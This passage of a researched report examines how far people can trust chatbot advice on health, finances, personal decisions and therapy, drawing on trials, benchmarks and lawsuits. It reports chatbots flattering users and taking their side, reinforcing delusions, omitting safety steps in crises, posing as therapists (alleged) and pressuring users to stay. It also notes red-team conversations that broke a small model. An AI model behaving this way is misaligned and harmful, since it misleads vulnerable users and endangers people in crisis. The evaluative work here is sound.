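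Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic version of the same cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. How often the models underestimated the four emergencies depended heavily on the format.

| How the model received the case and answered | Emergencies underestimated |
|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt, answer by letter | 17% |
| Message in a patient's words, answer by letter | 21% |
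| Message in a patient's words, answer in prose | 50% |

The model had told the patient to see someone that day in every answer behind the 50%, a figure that looks alarming because real users get prose. The scale had no same-day option, and the scorers counted the advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many answers also told the patient to check something and go to the emergency department if it was bad, but scorers cannot give credit for that in a one-message test.

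The 52% is therefore not a reliable measure of how often chatbots tell people in an emergency to wait a day or two. The retest doesn't show that chatbots are safe either, because an answer of "today" can be too late for someone struggling to breathe. It also doesn't show much progress, since the six models were right 81.8% of the time across all 60 cases with the original prompt, and ChatGPT Health had been right on 80.0% of the same versions. None of the six is among today's strongest models, and it is unknown how those would do.

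### What chatbots leave out

In the best-known case of injury from chatbot health advice, a 60-year-old man poisoned himself with bromide. He wanted to remove chloride, one of the two components of table salt, from his diet, and he read in a ChatGPT response that bromide could replace it. For three months he ate sodium bromide instead of salt. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that he arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital.

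The man had studied nutrition at college and regarded what he was doing as an experiment, so confidence in his own judgement may have contributed as much as trust in ChatGPT. A single case shows that this can happen, but not how often.

In October 2026 Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots, and none repeated the mistake. Illingworth thinks the problem now is what chatbots leave out. A larger test, *First, do NOHARM* (2025), supports this. It gave 1,100 tasks from medical consultations to 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools. Following the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

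A user is less likely to notice an omission than a false statement. Suppose a chatbot tells the man with the blood-pressure tablets that dizziness is a common side effect and that doctors often respond by lowering the dose. Both statements could be true, but if the chatbot doesn't also tell him to speak to his doctor before changing anything, he may halve his dose on his own.

Other tests give different rates of bad answers, partly because they use different questions and definitions. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, describes a test in which about a fifth of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". Physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions unsafe, according to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026).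 Even 5% is too high for a decision like the man's, in which the possible loss is far greater than the benefit.

A link to a web page doesn't guarantee a sound answer either. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, for which some private clinics sell stem cell treatments. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from such clinics, so a user who followed a link to check an answer would have found the clinic agreeing with it.

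### Money

More than half of American and British adults have asked AI for financial advice, according to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026). Advice about saving takes decades to prove right or wrong, so Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues simulated its long-term effects in *AI Financial Advice* (2026). They asked 1,000 adults to write questions about spending and investing. They then created virtual people with different incomes and savings, put the questions to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on their behalf for each simulated year, and had the virtual people follow the advice until old age.

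The advice was mostly sensible. It was to save while working, hold diversified funds of shares and reduce those holdings after about age 45. This is closer to what standard economic models recommend than people's usual behaviour is. Nearly all the virtual people over 30 built up a useful reserve. The answers also covered matters that users had not thought of. Only 6% of people mentioned having money they could get at quickly, but 83% of the answers did.

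The advice was worse when circumstances changed. Vereckey explains in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that the chatbots told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even if they had savings to live on. They also tended to let the mix of investments drift with the market. If an investor wants 60% of her money in shares and a good year raises that to 70%, a careful adviser would tell her to sell some, but the chatbots often did not. More detailed questions improved the advice on saving and spending but did not fix the drift.

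People who know less about money got worse advice. The virtual people who followed answers to questions from adults with low financial literacy had about 4% less wealth at 60 than those who followed answers to questions from adults with high literacy. The shortfall was nearly 6% for questions from adults who had never asked AI about money. Women's questions led to about 4% less wealth than men's. Roughly two-thirds of that gap came from how women and men wrote their questions, and the rest appeared when the researchers gave the models identical questions and changed only the stated sex. The advice to women wasn't necessarily worse, since the models mainly steered them towards holding fewer shares, which also lowers their risk, but a woman who asks a chatbot where to put her savings can't tell that a man would have got a different answer.

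The simulation assumes that people follow the advice exactly for nearly 70 years, which no one does. It also compares the advice only with people's existing habits, so it shows that the typical person could do better with a chatbot than without one, but not that a chatbot is as good as a human adviser.

Readers still prefer financial advice from humans. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures. They thought AI advice was more likely than expert or online-forum advice to mislead someone who knew little about money. The simulation's results fit that suspicion fairly well, although the questions were largely the cause there.

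Chatbots' financial advice may also be skewed toward particular companies. Vereckey reports that Vanguard's investment funds appeared in 6% of the models' answers, although fewer than 0.4% of the questions mentioned the company. Nothing indicates that Vanguard paid for this, and its name may just be common in the text that the models learned from, but a user could not tell from the answer alone whether the company had paid.

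### Work, relationships and major decisions

Chatbots' advice on everyday personal problems compares well with free advice from strangers. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline and collected four replies to each: the most popular comment, another highly rated one, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. People who give advice at work, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, ranked the replies without being told who had written them. They ranked both models above the most popular comment, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit.

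GPT-4o scored better than GPT-5 on every measure except flattery, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better adviser. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their "experts" may not strictly be experts. More importantly, the raters only predicted which advice would help, and nobody followed it. In the first UK trial, people did follow GPT-4o's advice, and weeks later they were no better off than people who had talked about hobbies.

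Decisions such as whether to leave a job or a husband are harder to study. No one could ethically assign people to receive bad advice about a divorce. Luettgau and colleagues describe most of the problems in their trial as relatively low-stakes, and say that even varying how serious the problems were would have been ethically very difficult. Advice about conflicts is a particular worry, because chatbots often take the user's side, which makes people surer they are right and less willing to make amends.

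People are more cautious about letting a chatbot act for them than about letting it advise them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues showed 121 people three AI advisers' replies to eight dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion that would mean less time with one's children. When participants then considered new tasks, they rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices if the task was to consult one, but in 38% if the adviser would act on their behalf.

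The most popular choice, at 40%, was an adviser that argued from the participant's own values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against, so participants did not simply want agreement. In the example of the promotion, this adviser might tell a devoted parent that the extra money was a way of caring for the children. The researchers inferred which option people would favour from a questionnaire about values, so some participants may have agreed with the recommendation. But people who choose an adviser for its reasons could be led to a bad decision by a chatbot that appeals to their values, such as devotion to family.

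### The cost of ignoring good advice

The Oxford trial shows that people can miss useful health information by disregarding what a chatbot tells them. If participants had copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned, they would have included a relevant one in about two-thirds of cases or more, roughly twice as often as they did. Their lists would also have been longer and contained more mistakes, but for someone deciding whether to see a doctor, missing a serious condition is usually worse than worrying about one they don't have.

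Accurate advice can also sound wrong. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment in which people read accurate advice about eating eggs with high cholesterol or about chest discomfort. The advice came from a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT, and either matched what most people expect or went against it. On a five-point scale, participants rated the human nurse's credibility at 3.53 on average, ChatGPT's at 3.21 and the AI nurse's at 3.13. Whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more than who gave it. People who accept only what already sounds right get little from any adviser, because the most valuable advice often changes someone's mind.

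How much someone loses by ignoring a chatbot depends on who else they could ask. The man with the tablets could have phoned a pharmacist instead, so he would have lost little by doubting the chatbot. A woman who can't afford a financial adviser may have only her own habits to rely on. The simulations suggest that a chatbot would improve on those habits, even if it gave her worse advice than it would give someone who knew how to ask.

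Professional training doesn't solve the problem either. In *First, do NOHARM*, the consultation study, physicians who worked with an AI often left out valuable recommendations it made, and they scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone.

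## Trusting a chatbot as a therapist

How well talking therapy works depends partly on how the client feels about the therapist. But the physicians who left out an AI's recommendations did not have to like the AI to benefit from it.

### Why therapy needs trust

Psychologists call the relationship between client and therapist the therapeutic alliance. It combines an emotional bond with agreement about the goals of treatment and the work each of them will do. Clients with a stronger alliance tend to improve more, but this could be because people warm to a therapist once they feel better. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, cite research that followed clients from session to session. When a client's alliance improved, their symptoms tended to be milder at the next session, even after the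 researchers allowed for the opposite effect, which also seems to be real.

Karen Yirmiya and Peter Fonagy offer an explanation in *Mentalizing Without a Mind*. People are normally wary of anyone who tries to change how they see the world, and people who have had bad experiences are often too wary to learn from anyone. They become less wary when they feel that someone has understood their story. Yirmiya and Fonagy call the resulting readiness to learn "epistemic trust".

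A client may believe that her friends only put up with her. A stranger couldn't convince her otherwise, but a therapist who first showed that he understood why she believed it might persuade her to test the belief by inviting a friend to dinner. According to this theory, she then learns from the dinner as well as from the therapist, and the change lasts only if life outside therapy supports it. The evidence for the theory is still preliminary.

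If this is right, misplaced trust is harder to deal with in therapy than elsewhere. The man who halved his blood-pressure tablets could have protected himself by being more suspicious, but a client who stays suspicious may get little out of therapy.

Feeling understood is also a poor sign that any treatment is taking place, because a chatbot can make people feel understood by flattering them, without any plan for making them better. In *Anna vs. Judith*, a trial of two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety, participants rated the therapeutic alliance as high after one week, and their ratings rose slightly over the next three. A treatment is unlikely to have done much in one week, so the first ratings probably reflected how the conversations felt more than how well the therapy was working.

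Yirmiya and Fonagy worry most about people with complex trauma or difficulties in relationships. Someone who has long felt misunderstood might be too ready to believe a machine that seems to understand them. They present this as a risk that follows from the theory, not one that researchers have observed.

### Mistaking a conversation for treatment

A user has a therapeutic misconception if she falsely believes that a chatbot is giving her the kind of treatment a clinician gives. The term comes from medical ethics, where it described patients who joined an experiment and thought the researchers had chosen its procedures to help them personally.

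A clinician assesses a client, chooses a treatment, watches for signs that the client is getting worse and has a duty to act if the client is in danger. A chatbot can write the same sympathetic sentences without doing any of these things or having that duty. People can take comfort in those sentences without being mistaken about them. A woman who confides in an app at night to avoid waking her sister may know that she is not in treatment.

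There is little evidence about how many users hold this belief. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 papers. Of the 32 that discussed possible harms in general terms, only two mentioned therapeutic misconception. One suggestion in this literature is that describing companion apps with words such as "compassionate" and "empathetic" encourages the misconception.

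Chan and Tse (2026), in *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges*, analysed what 69 Hong Kong pupils wrote after trying a chatbot and considering whether they would confide in an AI therapist. Chan and Tse saw signs of the misconception in some pupils' belief that AI gives more suitable advice. But 28 pupils opposed the idea of an AI therapist, 18 fully supported it, and 16 would use one only for minor matters. The pupils were taking a course on AI, which may have made them more sceptical than others their age.

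Users seem to have reservations. In the survey *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, about 80% of users found their conversations helpful, but only 45% would probably or definitely recommend chatbots for mental health. People who thought they were getting proper treatment would presumably recommend it more often. About 11% reported bad experiences, including feeling misunderstood, being flattered and getting wrong information.

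Some products invite the misconception. Moylan and Doherty (2025), in *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, describe how the companion app Replika also offered "coaching" for grief and panic attacks and had a section for crises. Wysa, a purpose-built mental health app, told users that it could not help in a crisis. Moylan and Doherty asked eight mental health and social care professionals to talk to both apps as their own clients might. The professionals gave both apps medium to low trust scores and feared that the generic replies could harm clients or make them dependent. These professionals tested the apps in 2023 and had, on average, less than two years' experience.

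Some users probably mistake a chatbot for a clinician, but nobody has shown how common this is. A better study would ask users what they think the chatbot would do if their mental health got worse.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

Researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States have been developing Therabot since 2019. It was the first generative AI therapy chatbot to go through a randomised trial. For *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to receive access to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

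Symptoms fell significantly more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group after both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives average reductions of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for worries about weight and body image. Users spent about six hours in total with Therabot and rated their therapeutic alliance with it about as highly as patients in ordinary outpatient therapy rate theirs. They rated its similarity to a real therapist at 4.9 out of 7.

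The 51% figure is the change among Therabot users, not the difference between them and the waiting list. People often volunteer for a depression trial when they feel particularly bad, so some would have improved anyway. Comparing Therabot users with a waiting list accounts for that improvement, but not for the effects of daily attention and of expecting to get better, because people on the waiting list had neither and knew they were still waiting.

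Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, called the results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial included no human therapists, so he was comparing Therabot's users with patients in other studies. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* recommends larger trials with an active comparison group, and notes that the eating-disorder participants were at risk of a disorder but did not yet have one. Jacobson and Michael Heinz, the first author, have since founded a company to bring Therabot to the public, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). In July 2026 the program was still in beta testing, and several more trials were finishing or about to start.

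Hlynsson and colleagues compared AI with human support more directly, in a trial of 263 adults with social anxiety. Most of them took a nine-week self-help course, and 176 also received written feedback on their exercises about once a week. An AI drafted the feedback for half of these, and human therapists, mostly students in their final term of clinical training, wrote it for the other half. The researchers told some participants the truth about who wrote their feedback and deliberately misled others.

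People who took the course improved much more than those on a waiting list. Their symptoms and alliance ratings did not differ significantly between AI and human feedback, regardless of who they thought had written it. However, the trial stopped early with little more than half its planned participants, so it does not establish that AI feedback is as good as human feedback. A licensed psychologist also read every AI message before it went out, but changed none.

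Participants had expected AI feedback to be less credible, but being told that an AI was writing made no detectable difference to how much they improved. If larger trials confirm this, a program can help people without misleading them about what it is. Participants who reported a stronger alliance also improved more later on, while earlier improvement did not predict a stronger alliance. This is consistent with the alliance helping people even when an AI is writing, but people who put more effort into the course might have both reported a stronger alliance and improved more.

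### How well a chatbot conducts a session

Researchers can also judge a chatbot by its technique. *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* reports on 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress who each had one chatbot session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. A second model tracked the time and prompted the chatbot when to move from getting acquainted to working on the problem, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*. Trained graduate students then rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which supervisors and researchers use to rate human therapists.

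The scale has a maximum score of 66, and 40 is the usual threshold for competence. The chatbot reached 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human practitioners across 18 earlier studies. The human average is just above the threshold, so many human sessions must fall short too. In the six best-conducted human studies, practitioners did not score significantly higher than the chatbot.

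The chatbot did better than humans at showing warmth and understanding, but worse at identifying a person's key beliefs, guiding them to their own discoveries and adapting the method to the individual. This matters for trust because clients would be judging the chatbot on its best skills. They can easily tell whether a therapist seems kind, but may not know whether the therapist has missed the belief behind their anxiety.

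The raters knew they were reading a chatbot's words, and they used a scale designed for audio and video. Arthur Herbener, who led the study, also warned that skill in a session is not the same as making people better. He thinks tests of AI therapists may need to detect flattery, which this scale was not built to do.

Limbic, a company that sells therapy software, reports much better results. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) had 227 people talk to a licensed CBT therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same kind of model with their company's software added to guide its clinical reasoning. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. The models with Limbic's software outscored the human therapists and scored 43% higher than the ordinary models.

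Outside that experiment, 52% of the people with the most exposure to Limbic's software recovered, compared with 33% of those with less exposure. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, and those who are recovering may well complete more sessions. Limbic also has an interest in the outcome. But its experiment compared the same models with and without the software, so it is good evidence that a general-purpose model does not automatically conduct therapy as well as it could.

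### Why results for Therabot do not apply to ChatGPT

Therabot's designers trained it on dialogues that followed established therapy methods, and gave it a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. More importantly, staff supervised the trial. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

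Staff made these 28 interventions among about 100 Therabot users, who sent 260 messages each on average. That is roughly one intervention for every 900 messages, but also about one for every four users. A member of the public who talks to ChatGPT about depression gets no such supervision, and the trial cannot show what would have happened to Therabot's users without it. Heinz himself said that no generative AI was ready to work fully on its own in mental health.

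One small trial seems to count against this distinction. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 147 adults to use a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or neither for three weeks. Scores on a standard depression questionnaire fell by about the same amount in both chatbot groups, and significantly more than in the group that used neither. On a second depression scale, and on measures of anxiety and well-being, neither chatbot group did significantly better than the third group.

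The trial had only about 50 people in each group, so it could have missed a real difference between the chatbots. ChatMind may also have had less chance to work, because 39% of its group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Still, the result suggests that someone with mild low mood may not need a specialised program to feel a little better. Supervision matters most for people who are much more ill, but this trial excluded anyone under treatment for a psychiatric condition.

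### Tests of stigma and crisis replies

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-4o against standards of good therapy. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and responded badly to some common and critical conditions. For instance, they encouraged delusional thinking, which the researchers attributed to sycophancy. Larger and newer models had the same faults.

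These faults would affect trust in opposite ways. A client who notices that a chatbot's replies demean people with her condition will probably trust it less and may leave. If the replies instead support a client's delusion, he will probably trust the chatbot more, so he has less reason to leave even though his conversation is more dangerous.

The models that Moore and colleagues tested are no longer current. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 recent models on 718 conversations in which a user discloses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and agreed on a list, for each conversation, of things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. A panel of three language models then scored the replies against these lists.

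The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted requirements, and the median model met 71.4%. The table shows where the median model fell short.

| What clinicians wanted | Median model | Best model on this item |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
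| Point to practical help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Give safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Current models seldom give harmful replies in these tests, but they often do too little to help. In 35.3% of conversations where a model fully recognised a crisis, it still left out at least one recommended source of help or safety step. Most of these replies offered some other route to human help. By the study's figures, the final reply mentioned no route to human help in about 6% of the fully recognised crises, and in about 2% the model never mentioned one.

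Rein and colleagues had clinicians revise model replies, and the revised replies met 98.7% of the requirements. The clinicians had the list of requirements in front of them, so this is not a fair estimate of what an unaided clinician would manage. The researchers also have only weak evidence that their score matches clinicians' overall judgement of whether a reply is adequate, and the length of a reply tends to affect the score. The large gaps between models are more informative, since they show that better replies are already possible. *K-Bench* (2026), a separate test of mental health conversations, found a similar spread. Leading models assessed several kinds of risk consistently, while weaker ones failed to explore the danger a person was in.

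Most of the DistressBench conversations contained no more than three messages from the user. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which people tried to make one of Google's smaller models misbehave. It did so in 18 of them, most often by flattering the user, and in ten it reinforced psychotic beliefs. Ordinary users are not trying to break a chatbot, so the rate means little for them, but the results show that a chatbot that replies well at first can still reply badly later in a long conversation.

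None of these tests shows how replies affect users, who may take a bad reply seriously or ignore it. Of the 29 studies of chatbots for mental health support that Diel and colleagues reviewed, 18 tested replies to invented messages and only two examined conversations with patients. They found no research on whether bad replies worsen users' mental health.

### How many users are in crisis

Neacșu (2026), in *AI in Psychotherapy*, reports OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 of how often ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neacșu puts ChatGPT's users at roughly 900 million a week, which would mean about 1.35 million people in the first group and 630,000 in the second. Some people may be in both.

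These numbers come from OpenAI's own software, and Diel and colleagues note that nobody outside the company has verified them. They don't measure whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. Suicidal thoughts and psychosis were common long before chatbots, and in any group of 900 million people, many will be unwell in a given week. The simplest explanation for most of these conversations is that the users were already ill.

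Diel and colleagues describe a study in which researchers questioned 3,843 adolescents at two points in time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The study concerns dependence rather than suicide, but it fits the idea that people often turn to chatbots because they are already struggling.

Even a low failure rate matters at this scale. On average, the 25 models in DistressBench mentioned no route to human help in about 2% of recognised crises. The same rate among the 1.35 million would affect about 27,000 people a week. OpenAI's models may do better or worse than that average, and many of those people will already know where to get help.

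### Deaths and lawsuits

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a relative's suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had become dependent on a romantic relationship with one of the app's characters, and that the company's chatbots had posed as a licensed therapist. The company argued that the chatbots' words were protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no court will decide whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

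Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, who had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. They allege that it became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him harmful information. OpenAI denies responsibility. In its reply that November, the company said that the boy had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that month, some over deaths and others over delusions. An August 2026 review by Diel and colleagues still describes the claims in such suits as allegations on which no court has ruled.

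Attachment fits Garcia's account best. The alleged romance would explain why her son cared so much about what the chatbot wrote, whether or not he believed what it said about other things. If he also believed a chatbot character was a real therapist, that would be a therapeutic misconception created by the company's product.

Product failure is central to the Raines' allegations, and OpenAI's defence does not rule it out. If ChatGPT did urge the boy to seek help more than 100 times, it repeatedly detected that he was in danger, yet the conversations continued. OpenAI acknowledged around the time of the lawsuit that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Misplaced trust may have played a part if he thought confiding in ChatGPT was enough help, but what he wrote is only indirect evidence of that.

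Illness and a product failure can both contribute to a death. A boy may have had suicidal thoughts for years and still have lived if a chatbot had answered differently. The messages cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot, and lawyers on both sides choose which ones to quote. No one sues over a conversation that persuaded someone to call for help, so even if a chatbot contributed to each of these deaths, the cases could not show how often chatbots make suicide more likely.

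### Delusions

Journalists and some doctors have described people whose delusions began or grew worse during long conversations with chatbots. The press calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. In the cases Neacșu describes, people believed that others were persecuting them, that ordinary events carried special messages for them, or that they were extraordinarily important. Some thought the chatbot was conscious, but many of the delusions were about other things. Many also slept and ate little, and their moods ranged from elation to despair.

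Delusions have long featured new technology, such as radios and satellites used for spying. Unlike a radio, a chatbot can agree with a user's delusion and elaborate on it. Diel and colleagues describe a theory in which this forms a feedback loop. The user states a suspicion, the chatbot endorses it, and the user takes the reply as independent confirmation and returns with a stronger version of the suspicion.

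Misplaced trust has a clearer role here than in the lawsuits over suicide. The loop works only if the user treats the chatbot's agreement as independent evidence, when the chatbot is mostly repeating what he wrote. Healthy people make the same mistake when they call a flattering chatbot "objective". Sycophancy is the product failure that makes the mistake possible. Illness may explain why a few people develop delusions while most just feel surer they were right in a quarrel.

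But the trust may also be a result of the delusion. A man convinced that his colleagues are plotting against him may trust a chatbot because only its replies support his belief. Heavy use can be a result too, since people who are becoming manic or psychotic often sleep badly and a chatbot is available all night. Long conversations at four in the morning may therefore be an early symptom of an illness that would have developed anyway.

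Only seven of the 119 papers in Diel and colleagues' review dealt with AI psychosis, and most of that work is theoretical. Case reports can't distinguish between these explanations because they include no similar people who did not use a chatbot. Researchers could learn more by checking whether patients who were already ill before they used a chatbot had delusions that grew worse in the weeks when they used it most. Tests show that chatbots sometimes encourage delusions, but not how often this makes someone ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

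### A chatbot or no care at all

For many users, the alternative to a chatbot is no professional help. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than half of adults with a mental illness receive any treatment, even in rich countries, and that waiting times average more than three months. Only 23% of people with depression in rich countries, and 8% in poorer countries, get treatment that meets minimum standards. Some people never look for help, because they want to manage alone or do not think they need treatment.

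The Therabot trial compared the program with a waiting list, which is the right comparison for its users because almost three-quarters of them were receiving no medication or other therapy. The trial is weak evidence that Therabot is as good as a therapist, but good evidence that a supervised program can be better than nothing for someone with depression or anxiety. The evidence that ordinary ChatGPT is better than nothing is much weaker, since it comes mainly from one questionnaire in Kuta and colleagues' small trial of people who had not come for treatment.

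Researchers have mostly measured the benefits and the dangers in different people. Hlynsson and colleagues excluded anyone with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide, and the students who had a CBT session with a chatbot had no diagnosed disorder. The most serious reported harms involve people such studies would have excluded. A chatbot could therefore be better than nothing for most people with mild symptoms but harmful to a few who are severely ill, and an average over both groups would hide the harm.

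The claim that a chatbot is better than nothing also applies only to users who would otherwise have had no help. Neacșu warns that overconfidence in chatbots could delay professional help, and Chan and Tse make a similar point, but neither measured any delay. A user who feels slightly better after talking to a chatbot may lose the motivation to call a doctor, and one with a therapeutic misconception may see no reason to call because she thinks her treatment has already begun.

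Chatbots might also bring some people to professional help sooner. They often suggest seeking it, and someone who has practised describing her symptoms to a chatbot may find it easier to describe them to a doctor. Most of the English pupils who used AI for support also had other help, but that does not show whether using AI delayed any of them in seeing a professional. To find out, researchers would have to follow people from their first symptoms to their first appointment, ideally after offering a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of them.

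A student who talks to ChatGPT during three months on a waiting list probably hasn't delayed her care, as long as she keeps her appointment. If she feels well enough after a month to cancel it, she may have recovered, but she may also have given up the only assessment by a clinician she was going to get.

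## What corrects misplaced trust

A notice that a chatbot cannot replace a clinician's assessment might persuade the student to keep her appointment. The same notice would probably have done little to help the man who halved his blood-pressure tablets, because he needed to know that one particular answer was unreliable.

In their paper on measuring over-reliance, Ibrahim and colleagues sort remedies by whether they change the model, the product around it or what the user knows. It also matters which mistake a remedy corrects and whether it preserves justified trust. A warning that made people reject every answer would end over-reliance but also make them lose good advice.

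### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

New York requires companion apps to tell users at least every three hours that no human is writing to them and that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", according to *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm* (Higley, 2026). California passed a similar law in October 2025 that focuses more on minors.

The best test of such a reminder found no effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o told to take their side. About a quarter of them saw a banner above the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human". They trusted the chatbot about as much as people who saw no banner, and were about as sure that they were in the right.

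The participants presumably already knew they were talking to a machine. A reminder corrects a false belief about what a chatbot is, but it does not identify wrong advice. It could still help a child who thinks a companion chatbot is a real person. New York's sentence about emotion could also help a user who knows his companion is a program but fears that it suffers without him.

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, think reminders may do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the opinion paper they published in February 2026. They argue that:

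- People in relationships with chatbots already know that their companion is not human, and become attached anyway.
- People confide in chatbots partly because a machine will not judge them or gossip, and confiding strengthens attachment. A reminder could therefore increase the attachment it is meant to prevent.
- Some users are sad that their companion is artificial. Reminding an isolated person of this may make her feel more alone.
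- In the most extreme case, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. One young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message.

The argument about confiding is the weakest of these. If users already know they are talking to a machine, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) also describes an experiment in which people revealed more when they believed the chatbot was a person.

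The argument about distress is stronger, because a fact can hurt someone who already knows it, as when a widow is told every three hours that her husband is dead. But the banner experiment did not measure distress, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo did not test reminders on distressed users. They don't want to abolish reminders, and call for research on when to send or pause them.

*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) goes further and suggests that it may be better not to intervene and to leave open whether an AI has a mind. That would spare some users distress, but the man who fears for his companion would keep worrying.

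Product changes address attachment more directly than reminders do. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, recommends that a companion never express jealousy or distress when a user leaves, and that users be able to delete its memories of them. These rules would not improve the companion's advice, and a company that adopted them would lose some of the extra time users spend chatting when a companion pressures them to stay.

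### Warnings about flattery

Two other groups in the banner experiment saw a more specific warning, that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". One of these groups also read that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

Both warnings lowered trust a little. About 55% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had seen the shorter warning would report lower trust in the chatbot's morals than one who had seen no banner. People who saw either warning also thought the chatbot less competent and less objective, and were less inclined to use it again.

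But the warnings did not reliably make people less sure they were in the right or more willing to repair the conflict. The results do not rule out a small effect on how right people felt, though there was probably not a large one.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest some reasons. The warnings didn't change how understood people felt, and flattery may work through that feeling. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. Older research found that flattery from humans influences people even when they recognise it as insincere.

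Everyone in the experiment talked to a flattering chatbot, so the fall in trust was deserved. The experiment can't show whether the same banner would lower trust in a chatbot that gave honest answers. It very likely would, since the banner doesn't depend on what the chatbot writes.

### Saying what a chatbot is for

A user with a therapeutic misconception needs to know that a chatbot is not treating her. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a message explaining this in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*. Their study used a vignette, a short description of an imaginary situation.

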